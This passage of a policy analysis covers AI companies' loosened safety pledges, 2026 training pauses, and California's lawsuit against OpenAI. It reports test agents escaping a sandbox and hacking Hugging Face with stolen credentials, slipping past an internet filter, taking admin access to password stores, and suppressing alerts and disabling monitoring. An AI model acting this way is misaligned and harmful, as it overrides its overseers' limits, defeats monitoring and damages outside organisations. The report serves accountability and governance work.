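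Anthropic has a stronger argument that stopping alone would do limited good. If three competitors have equally capable models, a pause by one protects the public from very little beyond that company's own models. A pause would do more good if Anthropic were well ahead, since nobody else could offer the dangerous capability yet. The new policy roughly follows this logic. According to a Time story summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Anthropic would consider a delay if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. But Anthropic would judge both conditions itself, and it could conclude that it had no meaningful lead just when a delay would be most expensive.

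The chief executive and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to the same report. The same people would have had to enforce the old one. They are free to revise the policy and have done so often. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July 2026, compared with three revisions from 2023 to 2025. Some of these may be minor corrections, but anyone relying on a particular sentence has to check that it is still in the current version.

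### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI had already made its own policy conditional. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

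These steps are better than a silent change, and the duty to announce the change is the most useful, because journalists could notice if OpenAI failed to do so. The weakness is that if OpenAI relaxes a rule because of a competitor, the competitor can cite that to relax its own, and each can claim to be responding to the other. Each change could look small while the two companies gave up most of the protection they started with.

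Google's promise had no such condition. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out uses including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required government certifications. The promise probably cost Google something, but it isn't clear how much the principles influenced the decision.

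In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Many people who want their country to be able to defend itself would agree, and a ban on all weapons work was not the only ethical position. The change also made it easier for Google to compete for military contracts. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Outsiders could have caught Google breaking the old promise by finding a weapons contract. The new commitment to international law is harder to check, because a company can claim to honor it while selling targeting software.

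### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at their own expense, apparently without any outside order to do so. Both paused training, and OpenAI also shelved a model.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the second pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed government websites. These included sites run by the Securities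 and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Anthropic announced a pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

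| What the company did | Trigger | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | No figure published |
| OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models in September | An agent escaped internet restrictions; agents had also probed government sites | No fixed end; OpenAI would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards | By OpenAI's account, a real competitive disadvantage |
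| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do | It missed its planned October release | Lost sales, amount unknown |
| Anthropic suspended riskier training environments | Its models had breached three organisations | Several weeks | No figure published |

In each case, the company presented the decision as its own. OpenAI's August pause comes closest to following an earlier rule. Its April 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards for a model with critical capabilities during development as well as before release. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, but it did not classify the model as critical until 1 September, so to its credit it acted before the rule formally applied. By the September pause the model had been classified as critical, so the rule may have required at least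 part of that pause. It is less clear whether any rule required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model exceeding its authority is a different problem from a model being good at hacking.

Anthropic suspended the work six months after dropping its general promise to stop, and there is no sign that a specific rule required the pause. Defenders of discretion can fairly cite this as evidence that a company may stop without having promised to. But Anthropic also chose how much to suspend and for how long, and it did not stop developing new models.

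OpenAI's claim to have suffered commercially is plausible. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi, who thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI over the summer, wrote that it now had "the clearly best offering", at least until OpenAI's next models appeared. Companies that depend on being ahead don't give up that position lightly. But carrying on was also risky. OpenAI was facing investigations and preparing to sell shares, and another attack by its models might have brought lawsuits or a government ban, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

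Most of the pauses also followed something that had already gone wrong. Executives can more easily justify a delay to employees and investors after their agents have broken into another company than when a team warns about a disaster that has never happened. Anthropic's old promise was meant for the second, harder case. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that case, because the company acted on internal tests before the public had the model. But customers would not want an agent that ignores its instructions, so the commercial and safety reasons for holding it back partly overlapped.

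### "As long as is necessary"

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei made a broader promise than the company's written policy contains. In remarks published by Hindustan Times, he said Anthropic would pace its work and spend "as long as is necessary" making sure it could be confident in the safety of its models. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

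Taken literally, this would require Anthropic to wait even if every competitor went ahead. That is hard to reconcile with its February policy, in which the company declined to commit to following its strictest recommendations on its own, or with Kaplan's view that stopping would help nobody. It also conflicts with thezvi's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry. Investors received a less demanding account of the company's intentions before they bought shares than the chief executive gave on the first day of trading.

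The statements are compatible if "confidence" means whatever satisfies Anthropic's leaders, who could then promise to take as long as necessary and still release each model on schedule. Amodei did not name a test, a minimum delay or a person who could disagree with him. He may also have changed his mind since February, after his company's own models broke into other organisations over the summer. Anthropic could show such a change by restoring a duty to pause in its policy, with conditions that don't depend on competitors and a body outside management that must agree before anyone removes the duty.

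He had a point about money, however. Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from the share sale, and Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that this "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month, according to thezvi. If delaying a model cut sales by a tenth, Anthropic would lose about $560 million a month, which it could afford for years. Losing customers permanently to a competitor would be much worse, and the share sale doesn't protect the company against that.

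### An accord without an enforcer

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed an accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". CBS News lists the signatories as Brockman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (SpaceX), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Sundar Pichai (Google). They promised "robust internal controls" in a document described as both a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". According to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) and other reports, the accord provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

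An auditor could be an improvement if it has full access and can publish its findings. But the accord is voluntary, and no regulator or court can penalise a company for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and said he would choose someone to oversee it. That person could embarrass a company publicly, or perhaps persuade agencies to stop buying from it, but could not use the accord to impose a fine or halt a release. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, so his appointee is unlikely to criticise a company for moving too fast.

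The companies do have some reason to comply. They have all made the same promise, which partly answers Anthropic's objection to acting alone, and none will want to be the first that the White House accuses of breaking its word. These incentives work best for duties that are cheap and easy to see, such as setting up a committee, and less well for expensive work that outsiders can't see.

Companies' earlier promises to the White House followed that pattern. From July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to outside testing and to protecting their models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was about half of the available points overall and 17% on protecting models from theft. A low score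 doesn't prove that a company did nothing, because security teams have good reasons to keep their methods private. But two years later, the public still couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept their commitment on theft.

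## Can courts and regulators hold a company to its safety claims?

No one enforces the White House accord, but the companies that signed it still have to obey the law. Charity law forbids using a charity's assets for other purposes, and consumer law forbids companies to mislead the public. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish. OpenAI has been accused of breaking all three laws. None of the main cases has yet produced a ruling on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission or deceived anyone about safety.

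### Musk sued too late

A charity in California holds its assets in trust for its charitable purpose. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations relied on this rule when they asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act against OpenAI. Their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* cites court decisions that require him to ensure such assets go to their designated purpose. A claimant must prove that the assets were held for a charitable purpose and that the people in charge used them for something else. A court can then remove directors, undo a transaction, or order those responsible to return the money to the charity.

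Elon Musk brought the best-known claim. He helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars in its early years. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, arguing that Altman and others had used the charity, which he had funded, to build a business that enriched them. OpenAI replied that Musk had once favoured a for-profit structure himself and now wanted to slow a competitor of his company, xAI.

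*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in spring 2026 before an advisory jury, whose verdict doesn't bind the judge. In May the jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge agreed.

Claimants have a limited number of years to sue, usually counted from when they knew or should have known about the harm. The limit protects defendants from cases in which witnesses have forgotten what happened, but it also means a late claimant loses no matter what the defendant did. Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late, so the verdict didn't decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. If he persuaded a higher court that he had sued in time, that would only reopen the question.

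The time limit for suing is a particular problem for donors when an organisation changes gradually. A donor who sued when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 might have been told that nothing unlawful had happened yet. A donor who waited for the December 2024 plan would have had to explain why the earlier steps were not enough warning.

Bonta has more time because California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. By the simplest count, he could challenge the 2019 change until 2029. But he declined to join Musk's suit. *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Mathew, 2025) reports that Bonta's office did not see how the suit served the state's public interest. Musk told the court that the office seemed to "misapprehend" his complaint, according to Law360's *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*.

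OpenAI also disputed the nonprofits' petition, telling Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. Bonta eventually accepted the restructuring on the conditions in the MOU. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI has since urged him to revisit that agreement, partly because Musk's lawsuit had produced new evidence. A failed suit can therefore still help another enforcer, since the emails and sworn testimony remain public. Bonta later took OpenAI to court, but over how it tests its models.

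### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. AI agents running on those models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that OpenAI has said only that the models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one it had not released.

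The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, around 700 according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and a "warning shot" for the world. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also told CBS News that it was "very weird and unprecedented" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions can be true, because the first incident of its kind is still foreseeable if a company had turned off the safeguards against it. Bonta has to prove something similar about OpenAI's testing.

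His best evidence would be earlier escapes. He alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the testing environment and were using other people's computers. In June, agents allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases from the complaint, including ones involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also allegedly gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including one that stores its passwords and keys.

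OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that this figure, the most quoted one, counts cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid. But OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, so the problem extended beyond Hugging Face.

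### What California calls misleading

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tested its models. The table pairs the assurances he describes with the conduct he says contradicted them, and adds evidence that could help a court decide. No court has ruled on the allegations.

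| Assurance, as the state describes it | Conduct the state alleges | Evidence that could help decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks | Monitoring logs, and records of who was on duty |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of a days-long attack from the victim | Automatic alerts, and what staff did about them |
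| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage | It used a "flawed and exploitable" testing environment | Internal reports of earlier escapes |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the protections in its public models when it trained and tested new ones | Its internal policies, and any exceptions to them |

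OpenAI may be able to justify removing the protections. Testers often switch safeguards off because a developer learns little about whether a model could attack a power grid if the model refuses to try. But containment then depends entirely on the sandbox and the people watching it, which makes the alleged monitoring failures more serious.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, the attorney general generally has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. He doesn't have to show that anyone relied on them or that any customer lost money or property, though private plaintiffs must have suffered such a loss.

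OpenAI could object that its assurances concerned research, not the chatbot it sells. Nike made a similar argument when an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under the same law. He alleged that Nike had misled the public in defending working conditions at its suppliers' Asian factories, and the suit didn't claim that the shoes were defective. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection than political debate. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled. The ruling helps Bonta, but OpenAI could still argue that a blog post about AI risk is part of a public debate.

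The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement by the company, so if it succeeds, a company could not avoid liability by promising less. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, as when factory fumes drift over a town. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on internet-connected computers, and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value. Courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids.

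### What the state could win

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would therefore be at most

$2,500 × number of violations × number of defendants liable

If a judge counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted a million misleading communications instead, it would be $5 billion. California courts have used the second method. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, calculated largely by counting the misleading materials it had distributed. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, but it may be hard to show how much OpenAI earned because of a reassuring statement about sandboxes.

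A court order could matter more. Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and test its models in secure environments. OpenAI could not rewrite such an order the way it can rewrite a policy, and defying the order would be contempt of court. The judge would still have to specify how secure those environments must be, probably with help from experts who disagree.

The case might also reveal what happened. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting". Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement could still include court-enforceable safety measures, but the public might never see the logs that showed why they were needed.

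Bonta says he has had trouble getting this evidence. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information and redacted documents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his demand for "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have given those briefings without handing over many documents.

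OpenAI's main public reply is that California seems to have singled it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that in response to the attack the company published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing further cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

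OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations in 2026, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If no developer knows how to contain such models, it is harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless. But that wouldn't excuse a misleading statement, because a company that can't reliably contain its models could tell the public so. The steps OpenAI took after July may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they don't show that its earlier assurances were accurate.

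California has a financial reason to go easy on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that an attorney general can act against a company even when the state's finances partly depend on it. But he is an elected official and the industry is unpopular, so the suit may also help him politically.

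### "Appropriate safeguards" and "constant oversight"

OpenAI may also argue that some of its assurances were puffery, meaning statements too vague for a court to treat as factual promises. In a 1997 dispute over lawn grass, a federal appeals court regarded the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but treated the claim that a grass needed 50% less mowing as a statement of fact that a competitor could try to disprove.

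Of the assurances in California's complaint, "appropriate safeguards" is closest to the slogan, because people can disagree about what is appropriate. OpenAI could say that the safeguards seemed appropriate until July. "Constant oversight" is more like the mowing claim. The attack lasted about 60 hours, and records should show whether anyone was watching during that time.

Even "constant oversight" is open to dispute. Johnson reports that the testing nonprofit METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If OpenAI had monitoring software running all night and it missed the attack, the company could say that the oversight was constant but ineffective. Bonta could reply that readers would expect oversight to include someone able to notice and intervene. The state paraphrased these assurances in the introduction to its complaint,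 and a judge would want to see OpenAI's original wording, because "we monitor our tests" is a weaker promise than "we monitor every test at all times".

Even a vague statement can expose a company to liability if it misleads by leaving something out. Suppose OpenAI's managers had read a report that agents were escaping from the sandbox, then published a post saying their safeguards were appropriate. The word "appropriate" would still be vague, but readers would reasonably assume that the company knew of no such escapes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If he can prove that its managers knew of this evidence, the puffery defence becomes much weaker.

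### Other regulators and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an industry-wide inquiry. Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it often negotiates a 20-year order and seeks penalties if the company breaches it. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it. A similar order could turn an AI company's loose assurances about testing into duties it could be fined for breaching.

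Hacking is also a federal crime, but prosecutors generally have to show that someone intended the break-in, and OpenAI says its agents took actions "that no human directed". In its civil claims, California can instead argue that OpenAI failed to contain the agents, which doesn't require proving that anyone wanted the attack.

Other states have started by asking for information. In August 2026 Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A group of 15 states wants answers about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Myrow reports that 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its records. The demand to preserve records is modest but useful,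 since a later lawsuit will need the logs.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over a different kind of safety, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. In June, the Florida Attorney General accused the company and Altman of ignoring internal and external warnings and putting speed to market first. The two kinds of case could reinforce each other, because both concern what OpenAI's managers knew when they reassured the public. But winning a case about how ChatGPT talks to teenagers would not establish that OpenAI tests its unreleased models carelessly.

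Investors can sue for deception too. They generally have to show that a false statement mattered to someone deciding whether to buy. For many claims, they must also show that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that they lost money when it came out. Companies regularly respond that general statements about safety are puffery, too vague for investors to rely on. Investors therefore act as a check mainly after a safety failure has reduced the value of their shares. If an attack harms outsiders but leaves the company's prospects intact, investors have little to claim.

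### Making a company follow its own policy

Deception law applies to the assurances a company chooses to give. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to describe their precautions. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

The law makes a developer's own safety policy binding. The developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) summarises as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It must then follow that framework and not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can seek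 a penalty for a breach, but can do so even if nobody is hurt.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring such a model to have protections against deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and it could find no sign of them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

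Rules that a company writes for itself can be hard to enforce when their wording is unclear. Courts often read an unclear contract clause against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and it protects a developer's reasonable, good-faith statements. The Midas Project also cannot ask a judge to settle the meaning. OpenAI could rewrite the disputed sentence for its next model, and outsiders would still not know whether it had broken the old one.

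SB 53 may also be a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent's theft of thousands of passwords may meet none of these conditions. That may be one reason Bonta cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute in the title of his complaint, although the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices would also let him rely on breaches of other laws.

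New York and the European Union have laws with overlapping aims. The table gives their main terms alongside California's.

| Law | Main duty for the largest developers | What a breach can cost | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
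| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can fine companies since August 2026 |

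The European fines can be much larger. At Anthropic's recent annual revenue rate of about $81 billion, a 3% fine would be roughly $2.4 billion, or 2,400 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Its power therefore depends less on what the company promised, because it can find a developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer followed them perfectly.

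The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and at least one of the models had not been released. Although the Commission can impose larger fines, it might therefore have had a harder case than California, where SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits to address a problem with frameworks that companies write themselves. An auditor could examine test records before anything goes wrong, whereas Bonta has had to subpoena OpenAI and then sue it to find out what went wrong. However, an audit's reliability depends on the auditor's independence. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. An auditor that hopes to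 sell testing services to the AI company it audits would have a similar reason to soften its criticism.

### Does liability reward vague promises?

If a court penalizes a company for promising "constant oversight" but excuses one that promised "appropriate safeguards", company lawyers will recommend the vaguer phrase. The public would then learn less about what AI companies do. Careful companies would also face more legal risk than careless ones, because careful companies make more of the detailed promises that a prosecutor can test.

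Anthropic kept the SB 53 compliance framework it published in December 2025 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. This separation lets a company put what it is certain to do in the document that carries penalties and its ambitions in the other. Two months later, Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy. SB 53 probably wasn't the main cause, because Anthropic gave other reasons and the legal duty attached to the separate framework. But anyone who wants to know what Anthropic is legally required to do now has to read the compliance framework rather than the policy that made the company known for caution.

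Companies also have reasons to make their safety claims specific. A bank that lets AI agents into its systems will want to know how the developer monitors them, and its security staff won't accept "appropriately" as an answer. Researchers choosing an employer may ask the same question. These pressures are stronger for products that customers use than for tests of unreleased models, where the people at risk may have no dealings with the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, and could have done so whether or not it was a customer.

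Mandatory publication solves part of the problem. Without SB 53, a lawyer could advise a company to publish nothing about catastrophic risk. The law requires the company to address a list of subjects, so readers can compare its answers with its competitors' and notice where it is evasive. But the company still chooses how firm its answers are, and it can comply by describing a loose process and following it.

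Food regulators require manufacturers to state the grams of sugar per serving, which leaves less room for vague promises than requiring them to publish a sugar policy would. AI rules lack a similar requirement. A law could make developers report how many times they lost control of an agent in the past quarter, how long they took to notice, and what share of their riskiest tests had a person on duty. OpenAI evidently has some of these figures, since it gave Bonta's office the number 80. The measures would need careful definitions, or companies would disagree about what counts as losing control.

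Legal claims that don't depend on a company's promises also give it less to gain from keeping those promises vague. If Bonta wins on public nuisance, a company with no published assurances would be as exposed to liability as OpenAI, because the court would be judging how the company tested its models. The Commission's power to find a developer's precautions inadequate likewise doesn't depend on what the developer has promised.

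Bonta uses OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to argue that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. The Associated Press reported that he also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A court would be right to consider this evidence, since a company that knows about a danger has more reason to guard against it, but another developer might respond to the case by no longer publishing such research. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring incident reports that the state can keep out of public records, so a regulator can learn of an escape without the developer having to announce it. That would have helped with the Hugging Face attack only if the duty to report had covered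 an agent that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody.

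## How can an outsider judge whether a reorganisation serves safety?

An attorney general can subpoena an AI company's logs, but customers, job applicants and small shareholders have to rely on leaks and what the company publishes. They can still judge whether a new board, a merged team or a rewritten policy serves safety, and it helps to choose a method before hearing the company's explanation.

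### Seven steps

These steps should work for most reorganisations. Many of the examples come from OpenAI, because so many of its documents are public.

1. Write down the purpose the company declared before the change. Otherwise the company can redescribe its purpose to fit whatever it has just done. In March 2025, while it was restructuring, OpenAI told the US government, "We're building AI to help people solve hard problems". By that standard, almost any useful product is a success. Not For Private Gain prefers the 2018 Charter as a standard, since OpenAI's promise there to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival might sometimes require it not to build the product at all.

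2. Compare the old and new texts, including any new document that covers the same ground. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the company's Preparedness Framework. It lacks the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and OpenAI now "may" seek outside input where it had planned to work with outside testers. Someone who checked only the Preparedness Framework would have found no change, because OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025.

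3. Map who can appoint, remove, veto and amend, before and after the change, and put the seven questions about enforceability to each power. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

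4. Trace the staff, the budget and the reporting lines. An outsider needs to know how many people did the work before and after, how much computing power they had, and whose approval they needed. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI for specific numbers on the support its safety committee receives, so that the public can follow them from year to year. Nobody can tell whether "significant resources" have shrunk.

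5. Look for decisions that cost the company something, and for occasions when it could have made one and didn't. By Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

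6. Ask what would have happened without the change. Suppose a company runs twice as many safety tests in the year after a reorganisation. If it also released twice as many models, the reorganisation may have achieved nothing. The company's own record over the previous few years is a useful comparison, and so is a competitor that kept its old structure.

7. State in advance what evidence would count against the claim. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain named five things to watch at OpenAI: whether directors took their separate duties to the nonprofit and the company seriously, whether the nonprofit gained a director with relevant expertise, whether it hired an independent chief executive, whether the safety committee got staff, and whether the company became more open. By the following September the nonprofit still had no chief executive and no known oversight staff, but Paul Christiano's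 appointment that month met the condition on expertise.

Because the campaign had published its list of tests ten months earlier, readers could see that it had not picked them to suit the result. A critic can still choose tests that a company is bound to fail, so it would help if companies published their own lists.

### Why costly decisions tell more than announcements

Almost any company that reorganises its safety work will say the change is good for safety. In May 2025 OpenAI told California's attorney general that its plan "advances the organization’s core principles". OpenAI needed him not to object, and it could have written the same about a plan that did nothing for those principles.

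The economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in 1973. Employers can't directly observe a job applicant's ability. But if less able people find a degree harder to earn, fewer of them will try, so having one is some evidence of ability even when the graduate learned nothing useful.

Spending alone doesn't show that a company is careful, because a careless one could also spend $50 million on advertisements about responsible AI. Letting an outside committee halt any release is better evidence. A company that already intends to hold back dangerous models gives up little by granting that power, while one that plans to rush them out could lose months of sales. Fewer careless companies will therefore grant it than would buy the advertisements, and fewer still will obey when the committee uses it.

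A company can also have more than one motive for a decision that involves giving something up. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 may have protected it from lawsuits as well as protecting the public. An outsider should therefore compare what the company gave up with what it might have lost by carrying on.

Easy actions can also be informative if the company refuses to take them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could easily clarify what its safety committee may veto by publishing the relevant contract language. Publishing reassuring language would be good publicity, so the company's silence counts against it, but only a little, because lawyers often advise against publishing any contract.

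### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much the kind of evidence matters. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a reorganisation serves safety and makes these guesses:

- The company is 80% likely to publish a reassuring announcement if the reorganisation serves safety, and 90% likely if it doesn't, because a company with something to hide may try harder to reassure people.
- Its safety committee is 30% likely to veto a release in the following year if the reorganisation serves safety, and 5% likely if it doesn't.

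In a hypothetical set of 2,000 reorganisations, 1,000 serve safety and 1,000 don't. Companies issue reassuring announcements for 800 of the good ones and 900 of the bad ones. An outsider who reads such an announcement should therefore put the chance that the reorganisation serves safety at 800 out of 1,700, or about 47%, down from 50%. Committees then veto a release in 240 of the 800 good cases and 45 of the 900 bad ones. After a veto, the chance rises to 240 out of 285, or about 84%.

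Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. The outsider multiplies the starting odds by a ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false:

1 × (0.80 ÷ 0.90) × (0.30 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 5.33

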